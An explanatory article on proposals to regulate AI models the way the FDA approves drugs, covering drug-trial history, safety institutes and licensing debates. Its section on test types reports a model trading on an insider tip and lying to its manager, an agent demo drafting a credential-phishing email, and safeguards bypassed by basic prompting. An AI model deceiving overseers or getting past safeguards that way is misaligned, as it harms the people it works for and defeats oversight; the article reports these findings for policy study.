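# Drug-regulator analogies and pre-deployment testing of AI models

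## How drugs are approved and how AI models are tested before release

In the United States, a company may sell a new drug only after the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed the company's tests and approved the drug. By contrast, a company that builds an AI model tests it, sometimes lets government researchers test it too, and mostly decides for itself when to release it. Since 2016, and far more often since 2023, scholars, company heads, officials and witnesses before legislatures have proposed making the release of AI models more like drug approval. These proposals mostly concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, such as the large language models behind chatbots. In *An FDA for AI?*, the Harvard researchers Carpenter and Ezell (2024) call the drug system "approval regulation" because it combines compulsory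 tests with a regulator's power to refuse approval.

### From molecule to pharmacy

A drug firm first tests a molecule on animals, partly to learn what dose is harmful. Before giving the drug to people, it must file an Investigational New Drug application, or IND, with the FDA. The FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, lists the contents: the animal data, information on how the firm makes the drug, the results of any earlier human research, and the protocol, which is the written plan of the study. The protocol sets out who may take part, how many people will be enrolled, what dose they will get and for how long, and what the researchers will measure.

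A team of specialists, including a physician, a statistician, a pharmacologist and a chemist, has 30 days to review the application. The team can impose a clinical hold, which delays or stops the trial, if the trial would expose volunteers to unreasonable risk, the investigators are unqualified, or the firm has told the FDA too little about the dangers. Holds are rare, and the FDA more often sends comments on the design and lets the firm go ahead.

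Human trials then run in phases, and the guide gives rough sizes and success rates for each.

| Phase | Participants | Length | What it asks | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 20 to 100 healthy volunteers or patients | Several months | How much can the body tolerate, and what are the acute side effects? | About 70% |
| II | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Are there signs that the drug works, and what side effects do patients have? | About 33% |
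| III | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Does the drug benefit a specific population, and what rarer harms does it do? | 25–30% |
| IV (after approval) | Several thousand patients | – | What harms appear once the drug is in use? | – |

At those rates, six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter Phase I get through Phase III. Phase II trials are too small to prove a benefit, so firms use them mainly to gather more safety data and plan Phase III.

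Enrolling more patients in later trials matters as much for safety as for effectiveness. If a side effect occurs in one patient in a thousand, a trial of 300 people has about a 26 per cent chance of including at least one case, while a trial of 3,000 has about a 95 per cent chance. A side effect that occurs in one patient in a hundred thousand would probably not appear in either trial, which is one reason to keep monitoring a drug after it goes on sale.

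If Phase III goes well, the firm submits all its evidence in a New Drug Application, or NDA. The customary standard, which the FDA's guide repeats, is adequate data from two large, controlled trials. The application also covers manufacturing and the proposed label. The FDA judges the drug for the conditions of use that the label describes. If the firm later wants evidence to support a significant label change, a new dose or a new way of giving the drug, it has to file another IND and run more trials.

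The FDA continues to monitor drugs after approving them. It often orders further trials (Phase IV), inspects factories and gathers reports of harm from firms and doctors. This collection of reports and data is called post-market surveillance. If the findings are bad enough, the agency can change the label or take the drug off the market.

### The vocabulary of a trial

Four terms from trial design come up often in the debate about AI. An endpoint is the outcome, fixed in advance, that researchers use to judge the trial, such as survival after a year or a fall in blood pressure. A comparator is what they measure the drug against, such as a placebo (an inert pill) or an existing treatment. Randomisation means assigning patients to the drug or the comparator by chance. Blinding means hiding from patients which one they are getting, and in a double-blind trial the researchers do not know either.

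The usual example of a randomized drug trial is a British test of the antibiotic streptomycin against tuberculosis, which the statistician A. Bradford Hill and his colleagues published in 1948. The FDA historian Suzanne White Junod writes in *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials* that post-war Britain could not afford enough streptomycin for everyone, which gave Hill's team a good reason to let chance decide who received it. Doctors tend to pick their healthier patients for a promising new treatment, which makes it look better than it is, and random assignment prevented this. The trial was not double-blind, because patients received streptomycin by injection and the team did not want to give the others placebo injections, but the result was still clear enough.

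The method spread slowly. One expert estimated in 1951 that 45 per cent of clinical trials had no control group, meaning no patients who went without the new treatment for comparison.

### Three laws and two disasters

Congress built the American system in three steps, and it took the second and third only after a drug had done terrible harm.

The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 dealt with products already on sale. Federal chemists could seize a drug if its contents or label were false. Makers had to declare eleven dangerous ingredients, such as opium and alcohol, but did not have to show officials any test results. In 1911 the Supreme Court held that the act covered false statements about a drug's contents but not about what it would cure. The next year Congress banned false claims "intended to defraud", so officials had to prove what the seller believed.

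Junod illustrates the result with Banbar, a "cure" for diabetes made of milk sugar and horsetail, which some diabetics took in place of insulin. When the government brought a case in the 1930s, the seller produced thank-you letters from customers. Officials paired the letters with their writers' death certificates. The court still found no intent to defraud, and Banbar stayed on the market until the law changed.

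A product called Elixir Sulfanilamide changed that. According to *Part II*, a page of the FDA's own history, a Tennessee company made a liquid form of a new drug against infections in 1937, with young patients in mind. The solvent was a toxic relative of antifreeze, and the company had not tested the mixture on animals or people. The medical history *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* reports 105 deaths. The FDA had legal grounds to seize the bottles only because "elixir" implied alcohol and the product contained none.

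The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required firms to submit evidence of safety before they sold a new drug, and the New Drug Application dates from this law. But if the FDA did not respond within 60 days, a period it could extend to 180, the firm could start selling. The FDA's history page describes this as pre-market approval. Junod explains more exactly that the law did not truly require approval, but in effect gave regulators a chance to object or ask for more data.

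The 1938 act also did not require proof that a drug worked. The FDA sometimes asked for it when a firm claimed to treat a deadly disease. The FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* explains that the agency considered a worthless drug unsafe if a proven one existed. In other cases, the evidence could be very thin. William Goodrich, a former chief counsel of the agency, remembered company doctors handing out samples to local physicians and receiving letters along the lines of "I tried it out on eight patients and they all got along fine."

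Thalidomide was a sedative that doctors in many countries also gave for morning sickness. Its American licensee, the William S. Merrell Company, applied to the FDA for approval in September 1960. Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer, reviewed the application. She found too little clinical evidence, especially on long-term toxicity, and refused to approve the drug despite heavy pressure from the firm. By the autumn of 1961, health officials abroad had linked the drug to severe limb malformations in babies, and the cases eventually numbered in the thousands. Merrell had meanwhile distributed the drug to nearly 20,000 American patients without the FDA's knowledge. Junod adds that doctors gave out samples without telling patients that the drug was experimental. The FDA identified 17 cases of birth defects in the United States.

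Congress passed the Kefauver–Harris amendments, *Public Law 87-781* (1962), in October 1962. A firm now had to wait for the FDA to approve a new drug before selling it, whereas previously it could go ahead if the FDA had not objected within 60 days. The amendments also required firms to provide "substantial evidence" that a drug does what its maker says it does when patients use it as the label directs.

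This standard is lower than it sounds. Junod points out that Congress chose not to use stronger legal phrases, such as "preponderance of evidence", and that a new drug did not have to be better than the drugs already on sale. The law was strict mainly about the kind of evidence, which had to come from "adequate and well-controlled" studies, so letters from satisfied physicians no longer counted. The amendments also required the informed consent of trial participants, with some exceptions, and regulations issued in 1963 defined the trial phases more clearly.

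The new law also required the FDA to review the drugs it had allowed onto the market between 1938 and 1962 on evidence of safety alone. The FDA hired the National Academy of Sciences to assess them, and the Academy's panels judged only 12 per cent of the drugs effective for everything their makers claimed. The FDA then simplified the panels' verdicts to "effective" or "ineffective", and about a third of the drugs were rated ineffective.

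### From training run to release

An AI model's path to release is shorter and much less settled than a drug's. The developer first trains the model. Software adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well, and further training teaches it to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Along the way, the developer measures what the model can do, checks how it responds to dangerous requests, and hires outsiders to attack its safeguards. The developer often publishes a summary of the results. Tests like these are called pre-deployment evaluations when they take place before release.

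A safety institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI, may then test the model as well. Britain and the United States each founded one in November 2023, and Japan, Canada, South Korea and others followed. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since October 2026.

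Neither institute has the power to approve or refuse a model. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the American centre works through voluntary agreements with developers and focuses on risks it can demonstrate, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported in 2026 that a presidential order also asks companies to show the government powerful new models before release.

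Britain's AI Safety Institute (2024) described its methods a few months after it opened, when it had about two dozen researchers. It could not test every model, so it chose models by estimated risk, considering how much computing power had gone into training them and how accessible they would be. It tests models before and after release. It keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can use them to manipulate the results, and it publishes only some of its findings. It does not certify models as safe, and companies decide whether to release them. Its first public analysis of its results, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* (AI Security Institute), drew on two years of testing.

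A developer can release a model by letting people use it through a website or programming interface while keeping the weights on its own computers, by publishing the weights for anyone to download, or by doing one and then the other. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026, with the weights due by 27 July. After release, the developer usually keeps changing the product, for example by training the model further, tightening or loosening its safeguards, connecting it to new tools, or replacing it with another version.

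### Four kinds of test

The British institute's 2024 description lists four kinds of evaluation. Its examples come from models of 2023 and earlier, which were far weaker than those of 2026, but the examples still give a fair idea of what testers do.

Automated capability assessments are sets of questions that testers put to a model and score. They are easy to repeat, so they suit comparisons between models or over time. When the institute put 101 microbiology questions to models from 2021 to 2023, accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to 60 per cent. The institute calls such tests broad but shallow, and uses them to decide what to examine more closely. When the American centre released draft guidance on this type of test, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) described consistent practices as only beginning to emerge.

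In red-teaming, subject experts try to find out what a model can do and to break its safeguards. Working with the company Faculty AI, the institute found that users could immediately get past a model's safeguards with basic prompting and get help with a task that had both harmless and harmful uses. More elaborate techniques took a couple of hours. In some cases no special prompting was needed, because the safeguards did not react to a harmful request.

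A human uplift study measures how much better people perform a task with a model than without it. The institute studies harmful tasks and compares the model with existing tools such as internet search. Its early work on cyberattacks, with the security firm Trail of Bits, did not measure uplift. Experts scored the model's performance on each step of an attack against that of human experts, but no group of people attempted the steps without the model. The institute concluded only that models might help novices with a limited number of tasks, and it warned that wrong answers could leave a novice worse off. Standards for uplift studies are still being developed, and NIST is taking comments on a draft guide until 22 February 2027.

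Agent evaluations test systems that pursue a goal over many steps, with tools such as a web browser. In one demonstration, which the institute prepared with the research organisation METR, an agent received a single instruction to steal the login details of a student who had volunteered for the part. The agent made a plan, researched the student accurately and drafted a convincing email, but failed to finish setting up an email account to send it from.

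Other agent tests assess conduct more than skill. Apollo Research, another of the institute's partners, had a model manage the share portfolio of an invented company that was short of money. The model had been told that insider trading was illegal, but when a simulated colleague passed on an insider tip, it bought the shares 70 per cent of the time and often lied about the tip when its manager asked. The institute presented this as a single example and drew no conclusion about how often a model would behave that way outside the simulation.

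## Who compared AI models with drugs, and what they wanted from the comparison

People calling for "an FDA for AI" have asked for at least four different things. The first is licensing, so that a company could not release a powerful model until a government agency agreed. The second is staged trials, in which a few people would use a model before millions did. The third is a requirement that companies run tests and give the results to a regulator, whether or not it could also refuse a release. The fourth is post-market surveillance, with the power to withdraw a product that turns out to be harmful. American drug law has all four, but a person can want any one of them without the others. The best-known supporter of an "FDA for AI" did not mention the FDA in the testimony that earned him that label.

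### An agency for algorithms

The lawyer Andrew Tutt (2016), in *An FDA for Algorithms*, argued early and at length that some software should need government approval before anyone could sell it. He worked at the US Justice Department but wrote in a personal capacity, and a law journal published the article in 2017. Tutt wrote before chatbots became a concern and focused on machine-learning systems, which learn from data how to do a task instead of following a programmer's instructions. He expected them to drive cars, trade shares, screen job applicants and help run the power grid.

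Tutt chose drugs because nobody can know enough about them in advance. A firm developing a drug starts with what he calls "little better than smart guesses" about why it might work, and the body's chemistry is so complicated that side effects are hard to foresee. Pfizer was developing Viagra for heart disease when it discovered that the drug caused erections. He thought machine-learning systems were similar, because their makers cannot reliably predict when they will fail and often cannot explain a failure afterwards. He thought this also made the courts a poor remedy. If a hiring program turns down too many women, the cause might be a programming mistake, prejudice in the training data or chance, and a rejected applicant has little hope of finding out which.

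Approval was the strongest power on Tutt's list, and he meant the agency to use it sparingly. The agency would sort algorithms on a five-step scale, from fixed instructions with predictable results to software that can improve itself, and leave most of them alone. It could publish standards for testing, or make companies disclose how a system works and what mistakes it tends to make. Companies would have to prove safety before release only for some algorithms in some uses. The agency could also attach conditions, such as approving a driving system for highways only, and the law could then punish anyone who used it elsewhere. That is stricter than American drug law, which lets doctors prescribe an approved drug for other purposes.

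Tutt also wrote sample standards that look a lot like the endpoint of a clinical trial. One would require 95 per cent confidence that a self-driving car would be involved in fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, a figure he took from American road deaths in 2012. Even a car that never had a fatal accident would need to drive about 265 million miles before its maker could claim that much confidence. Fatal accidents are at least a clear thing to count, but it is much less clear what the equivalent number would be for a general-purpose chatbot, which has many uses and can go wrong in many ways.

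The rest of Tutt's case was mostly historical. Congress had strengthened the FDA after drug disasters, and he wanted Congress to act on algorithms before an equivalent disaster. That is a fair point about politics, but the comparison depends on whether a trial would catch an algorithm's failures as well as it catches a drug's side effects, and the history doesn't show that. As a model for the new agency's design, he preferred the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to the FDA. The bureau, a federal regulator of loans and credit cards, had a single director and could bring its own court cases.

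### Trials before mass release

Olaf Groth, Mark Nitzberg and the computer scientist Stuart Russell focused on the order of testing. In *AI Algorithms Need FDA-Style Drug Trials*, an essay republished by the Information Professionals Association, they contrasted the staged testing of drugs with the practice of software companies, which usually check only that new code runs as intended and that an update has not made the rest of the system worse. They compared this to checking that a pill is pure without finding out what it does to the patient.

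The psychologist Gary Marcus took a similar idea to the US Senate on 16 May 2023, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Marcus is an emeritus professor at New York University who has founded AI companies and often criticises the field. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the official record, shows him asking for all four things during the hearing. In his opening statement he wanted independent scientists to examine AI systems before wide release, as part of a "clinical trial like safety evaluation". When Senator John Kennedy demanded specifics in plain English, Marcus's first request was "a safety review like we use with the FDA prior to widespread deployment". A company would have to make a safety case, an argument backed by evidence, and explain why the benefits outweighed the harms. Qualified outsiders would judge the case. Marcus also wanted an agency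 that could monitor products after release and recall them.

The number of users mattered most to him. He would let a company release a model to a million or even ten million people without outside review, but not to a hundred million, because a smaller release might reveal problems while there was still time to act. He told TechCrunch that anyone who wants widespread deployment should do a trial first.

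This only roughly resembles a trial in stages. Marcus did not say what the first million users would be compared with, what the company would measure, or what result should stop the next stage. He told the senators twice that he was not an expert on designing a regulator, so it would be unfair to treat his answers as a detailed plan.

### What Altman said and what the headline said

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified beside Marcus and supported much of what he said, but gave a different proposal when Kennedy asked him the same question. Altman wanted a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. He also wanted tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could copy itself and escape onto outside computers, and independent experts to audit the results.

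Another senator, Jon Ossoff, asked Altman which models the law should cover. Altman thought a threshold of computing power would be easiest to write down, but he preferred one based on what a model can do, such as change people's beliefs or behaviour, or help someone create a new biological agent. He wanted lighter rules for smaller companies and for open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use.

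In his spoken testimony, Altman compared AI with nuclear technology and never mentioned the FDA. He raised the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) himself, as a precedent for international control. When Senator Peter Welch compared an AI licence with a nuclear reactor licence, Altman called it "a great analogy". According to a Reuters summary quoted by National Review, his written testimony proposed licensing or registration, with safety standards that might include testing before release and publishing the results. OpenAI's leaders also used the nuclear comparison outside the hearing. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA* quotes them as expecting to need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence.

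Altman and Marcus differed in what they wanted AI companies to show, as well as in their choice of metaphor. A drug company has to show that its product works, and Marcus wanted AI companies to show some benefit too. Altman's tests were only about danger, so a harmless but useless model could pass them.

Altman described a practice that sounds like a staged trial, except that each stage is a new model. OpenAI released systems while they were still fairly weak, so that people and institutions had time to adjust. He called this iterative deployment, and thought that building a very powerful system in secret and releasing it all at once would go badly. A drug trial, by contrast, tests the same molecule in a growing number of patients, so what researchers learn at one stage is about the drug they will test at the next.

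| | Permission before release | Trials in stages | Evidence | After release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutt | Approval for a few kinds of algorithm | None | Studies agreed with the agency | Penalties for unapproved uses |
| Marcus | Approval before mass release | A trial before wide use | A safety case that outside scientists judge | Monitoring and recall |
| Altman | A licence above a set level of capability | None required | Set tests and independent audits | Loss of the licence |

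On the day of the hearing, the libertarian magazine *Reason* published an article headlined *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Wants an FDA-Style Agency for Artificial Intelligence*. The article itself credits the drug comparison to Marcus and the nuclear one to Altman. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* also attributed the proposal for an FDA-like review to Marcus. But Altman was still linked to the idea later, when the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation that studies the power of technology companies, collected quotations to show who was talking about an "FDA for AI". It included Altman's answer to Kennedy, which does not mention the FDA.

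At the hearing, Welch compared a federal commission to oversee digital platforms with the bodies that Congress set up for railways and Wall Street. Two days later, he and Senator Michael Bennet introduced a bill to create the commission. But here too, the FDA comparison came from someone else. In *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter (2024) quotes an observer who described the bill as creating "a kind of FDA" for automated content. By this point the phrase could mean almost any new agency with some power over AI.

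### Licences, with or without the drug comparison

The two senators who led the hearing seemed unlikely supporters of a licensing agency. Richard Blumenthal, the Democratic chair, said you could think of five failures for every success in government regulation, and he named the FDA as an example. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, said agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they oversee. He suggested letting people sue AI companies instead.

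Four months later, both of them proposed a licensing agency. Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* dates the announcement to 8 September 2023 and lists a licensing regime under an independent oversight body as the framework's first goal. According to DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or "high risk" AI models* (2023), the licence would cover advanced general-purpose models such as GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, and models for risky uses such as facial recognition. Infradapt's *Senators Call for Government Oversight and Licensing of ChatGPT-Level AI* (2023) says applicants would have to test their models before deployment. The oversight body could audit applicants. The framework also included Hawley's idea of letting private citizens sue, according to Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI*. It never became law.

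This licence would apply earlier than drug regulation does. A company would need it to develop a powerful model, whereas a drug firm has to apply to the FDA only when it wants to test a drug on people. The senators' rule makes more sense if a model could be dangerous before its release, for example because somebody might steal it, which is closer to the worry about nuclear material than to the worry about drugs.

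Markus Anderljung and colleagues also argued for licences in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). Carpenter summarises their plan as ways to set and update safety standards, let regulators see what developers are doing, and make developers comply. To secure compliance, they suggested a government licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and possibly one to develop it. In the passage that the AI Now Institute reprints, they note that air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking have similar requirements. They also cite a January 2022 poll in which 52 per cent of Americans supported having a regulator approve certain AI systems in advance, "akin to the FDA". Their case for a licence would be about as strong without the comparison to drugs.

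Opponents took the drug comparison more seriously than some of the supporters did. Reason objected that a new drug takes 12 to 15 years to get from the laboratory to a patient, and that people die while they wait. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson attacked licensing and several milder proposals in the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*, warning of technological stagnation. Marcus had himself warned at the hearing that heavy rules might keep out small companies and leave the market to the big ones.

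Delay is a good objection to long compulsory trials. Carpenter points out that the main burden of drug regulation is the experiments a firm must run, not the agency's decision at the end. But delay is a weak objection to the reporting of harm, which holds nobody up because the product is already on sale. An argument against "an FDA for AI" may therefore succeed against one of the four demands without affecting another.

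### Making companies find out

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, drew unusually broad lessons for AI policy from the FDA. In *Safe before Sale* (2023), Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop applied the FDA's methods to foundation models, the large general models on which other companies build products. The extract in the AI Now Institute's collection praises the FDA for finding and reducing risks at every stage, from before a product is designed through to monitoring after it is sold. Carpenter describes their proposal as an explicit licensing regime modelled on the FDA's, so it connects licensing with the drug comparison, as Altman's testimony did not.

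The AI Now Institute then brought together former officials, doctors, lawyers, computer scientists and journalists for its own study, and published their main conclusions in early 2024 as *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?* The memo calls "an FDA for AI" a "blunt metaphor" and recommends looking at the agency's separate powers instead. The participants did not agree on everything, but the memo's most interesting conclusion is that the FDA's great achievement may have been getting information from drug companies. Before the agency existed, outsiders knew little about how the industry worked. Once companies had to run studies and submit the results, a field of expertise grew up around the evidence.

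The group wanted something like this for AI, covering benefits as well as risks. People debating AI policy tended to ask how a system might cause harm and to assume that it worked. A regulator cannot weigh harms against benefits that nobody has measured, and the memo criticizes the lack of clear evidence of benefits.

The memo gives mixed support to the idea that a regulator could get this evidence without the power to refuse approval. It describes FDA-style documentation rules, even alone, as a large improvement on the existing lack of accountability. But it also calls approval before sale potentially the most powerful stage of regulation, because that is when a company has the most reason to cooperate. A drug firm hands over its data because it cannot sell the drug otherwise. An AI company that could release its model anyway might prefer to pay a fine, and the group thought penalties would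 have to be far larger than usual to matter to some of the world's largest companies. A regulator could therefore demand evidence without requiring a licence, but that demand would probably be harder to enforce.

The participants were also unsure which AI products the FDA's methods would suit, but thought they would transfer best to specific applications, which can be tested for safety and effectiveness for their purpose. Nobody can list beforehand the possible harms of a general model that underlies many applications, and the participants suggested that financial regulators' approach to risks across the whole banking system might be a better guide for such models. At the Senate hearing, Christina Montgomery of IBM had also wanted the law to regulate uses of AI instead of the technology. Senator Mazie Hirono was not convinced, because the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud.

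Others have called, less prominently, for harms to be reported after release. The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which advises the US president, wanted a system to collect reports of harm from AI, and Carpenter notes that it used the FDA's system for drugs as a reference point. Such a system requires no licence or trial. The AI Now Institute also liked the idea, but its experts warned against relying on checks made after a sale. The FDA has less power once a drug is in commercial use, though doctors and insurers provide a second check by refusing to recommend or pay for drugs they think are no good. AI had no comparably developed check. It can also be hard to trace a harm to one component when several companies have contributed to a product.

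### How Britain introduced its institute

The drug comparison came from outside Britain's AI Safety Institute. Rishi Sunak (2023), in the *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, did not use it when he announced the institute on 26 October, and the government did not use it in the founding paper the next month. (An official in Washington did eventually take it up, in May 2026, when the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett spoke of testing models "just like an FDA drug".)

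Sunak began with a complaint that drug regulators would recognise, that the only people testing the safety of AI were the organisations developing it. He said the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework", because they had reasons to hurry and even they did not always understand what their models might become capable of. He added that only governments could properly assess risks to national security.

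The homework phrase only partly fits drug regulation. Drug companies test their own drugs, and the FDA evaluates the results. Sunak was offering a government body that would do some of the testing itself but give no verdict.

He wanted to hold off on a law partly because he generally favored innovation, and partly because he doubted that anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not fully understand. Supporters of the drug comparison reply that a law can make companies find out what lawmakers don't know. In 1938 Congress did not need to know which new medicines were poisonous in order to require safety tests. But this argument applies less well to AI. A simple animal test would have shown that Elixir Sulfanilamide was poisonous, while in 2023 there was no agreed test that could show whether a chatbot was dangerous, so a law requiring one would have had to leave much of the test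 unspecified.

Sunak wanted an expert panel on AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises research for governments and has no regulatory power. He also hoped countries would work together to make sure AI systems were safe before release. This is close to the title of the Ada Lovelace report, but Sunak proposed no power to hold a system back.

In her foreword to the institute's founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the technology secretary Michelle Donelan called the release of ChatGPT a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that surprised the United States in 1957. The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI. Preventing surprise mostly requires knowing what a model can do, so the government designed the institute to find that out. The paper gave it no say over releases and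 specified that an evaluation is not a pass/fail test.

The government did mention other regulated industries, in one sentence about sharing information. It first listed several things that the institute might support, including ways for researchers and the public to report harms from AI systems in use, and for companies to disclose information to bodies responsible for public safety. It then noted that several of these had parallels in cybersecurity, nuclear power and food safety. Medicines would have been an obvious addition, since drug regulators have collected reports of harm for decades. It is unclear from the paper whether they were left out on purpose.

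The British plan included two of the four demands in a weak form. The institute could support the reporting of harm, and it would gather evidence by testing models. It depended on the companies for access to those models. They had promised an earlier government taskforce priority access to their systems, and the government wrote that it would seek the same for the institute.

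## Approval regulation: required tests joined to a power to refuse

Britain's institute could test a model but had no say over its release. Carpenter and Ezell reserve the term "approval regulation" for systems in which a regulator makes a firm test its product before taking some further step, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may take it. The step need not be a sale. The FDA also practices approval regulation when it reviews animal data before deciding whether a drug firm may experiment on people.

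Other kinds of regulation lack required tests, the power to refuse, or both. Under a disclosure rule, a firm must report information but does not need permission to proceed. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report certain test results for their most powerful models, but did not make release depend on the results. In an audit, outsiders check a firm's work from inside. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and regulators track hundreds of figures for each bank every quarter, but they do not approve each loan before it is made. Under registration, the government only learns that a product exists. Until 1963, drug makers in Britain had to register new drugs with the Ministry of Health, and the main check on safety came after a drug was on sale, according to Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on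 Innovation*.

Conformity assessment, which the European Union's AI Act requires for high-risk uses of AI, comes closest to approval because the firm must complete it before release. The firm must show that its system meets set standards, whereas a drug regulator weighs the experimental results for each product and can find them inadequate.

Liability makes a firm pay for harm after it happens. *First, Do No Harm* (2023) prefers product liability to agency approval for AI, arguing that licensing procedures could never keep up with the technology. Tutt doubted that victims could trace the cause of a harm. The political scientist David Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, a 1977 article on the American drug debate, thought the law of damages was difficult to use against makers of prescription drugs. Carpenter and Ezell point out that approval usually exists alongside liability and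 other rules.

### Why the tests and the veto need each other

A firm left to itself tests a product until the firm is satisfied. A regulator usually wants more evidence, so a firm that needs the regulator's consent runs more tests. It also follows the regulator's methods, since results obtained another way might not count. The regulator has a strong reason to write careful testing rules and check that firms follow them, because it must base its decision on the results.

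Seidman quotes page counts that illustrate the effect. The drug company Parke-Davis sent the FDA 27 pages about a new product in 1938, 430 pages about another in 1958, 12,370 about a contraceptive in 1962 and about 72,000, in 167 volumes, about an anaesthetic in 1968. These were different drugs, and the count was rising well before Congress strengthened the law in October 1962, so the law cannot explain the whole increase. Still, no company would compile that much material unless a regulator required it.

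The veto also influences how a firm behaves between applications. Drug companies earn more from their newest products than from older ones, partly because patents expire, so even a rich company needs the regulator's goodwill for its next drug. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for approving AI models, expects AI developers to have the same incentive because rivals' models overtake theirs within about a year.

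Required tests are much less effective once the regulator can no longer refuse approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of the drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. The companies had made 85 commitments to carry out further studies after approval, and five years later they had fulfilled 26 of them. A veto is also of little use when the evidence consists of doctors' testimonials, as it often did before 1962.

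### How sure a regulator needs to be

A simple model shows why a firm and a regulator can look at the same evidence and disagree. The numbers are only an illustration. Suppose a product is safe with probability p. If it is safe, releasing it brings a benefit B. If it is not, releasing it does harm H. The average result of release is pB − (1 − p)H, which is above zero when

p > H / (B + H).

If the benefit is 1, a firm that would itself bear a harm of 1 breaks even at p = 0.5 and, in this simple model, stops testing there. A regulator that also counts the harm to everyone else might put H at 9, and would then require p to reach 0.9. If failure would be a catastrophe, with H at 9,999, the regulator would require p to reach 0.9999.

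To estimate how much more testing that is, suppose everyone starts with a 0.5 probability that the product is safe, a safe product passes every test, and an unsafe one passes each test half the time. Each pass then doubles the odds that the product is safe.

| Harm counted (benefit = 1) | Chance of safety needed | Tests the product must pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | None |
| 9 | 0.9 | 4 |
| 9,999 | 0.9999 | 14 |

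The harm in the last row is more than a thousand times the harm in the row above, yet it requires only ten more tests. This assumes that the tests can catch whatever is wrong. Suppose instead that one product in a hundred has a fault that none of the tests can detect. Then, however many tests are run, one dangerous product passes for every 50 safe ones, and the chance that a product that passes is safe never rises above about 0.98. That would satisfy the regulator who wants 0.9, but the regulator who wants 0.9999 could never reach it with more of the same tests and would need a different kind.

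In the model, liability brings the firm's threshold closer to the regulator's by making the firm bear more of the harm itself. But a firm cannot pay out more than it has, so the threat of damages stops growing at about the point where the harm would bankrupt it. *Certified Safe* makes a similar case for regulation, arguing that the largest risks from AI fall on whole populations while developers and users collect most of the rewards.

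### The conditions behind drug approval

Drug approval depends on facts about drugs and the drug industry, some of which the law itself helped to create. Carpenter and Ezell list the main ones:

- The regulator can say what the product is. For a drug it is a molecule. An AI model is harder to pin down, because its developer and others keep changing it.
- It knows which firms are involved. A firm has to claim a patent to profit from a drug, and one named sponsor has to submit the application.
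- It can measure the risks. Researchers have studied liver damage from drugs for so long that they know where to look for it and can estimate how likely it is. Nobody can yet do the same for the worst harms that people fear from AI.
- It can see the tests happen. A firm must file with the FDA before it tests a drug on people, and hospitals, funders and outside statisticians see the work as well.
- It can see firms developing and selling products. Selling a new medicine in secret is difficult, partly because insurers pay only for drugs they recognise. (Nutritional supplements are one of the exceptions.)
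- It can enforce its rules. There are few enough drug companies to watch, and doctors, insurers and the courts all add some control of their own.

AI meets some of these conditions. The companies that build the leading models are well known, and training such a model takes so much computing power that data-centre owners could notice it. But the company that offers a model to the public may not have built it, and may lack the information to test it properly.

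An unreleased AI model is also a bigger worry than an unreleased drug. A drug that fails its trials is unlikely to be stolen and used, but a thief who copies an AI model's weights has the whole working model. A regulator that acts only before release could therefore be too late, so Carpenter and Ezell ask whether developers should also need approval for large training runs.

They consider two obstacles the most serious. One is enforcing rigorous testing and limits on development and release. The other, perhaps more important, is that drug approval relies on large samples and well-defined risks, while AI has no established indicators of catastrophic risk.

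Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval regulation for AI. American drug law took more than half a century to move from seizing bad products to demanding proof that drugs work, and the science of testing developed along with it. They suggest that regulators could learn from lighter AI rules, such as reporting, how to run a stricter system later. They acknowledge that this approach is risky because, although Congress was able to fix drug law after Elixir Sulfanilamide, some of the disasters people fear from AI might not leave a second chance.

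### Two gates for an AI model

*Certified Safe* is useful because it turns the slogan into a procedure. It borrows more from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) than from the FDA. The FAA certifies each new type of aircraft before an airline can fly it. Under the plan, a hypothetical regulator called the Federal AI Administration would oversee any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. In 2024, no known model had used that many.

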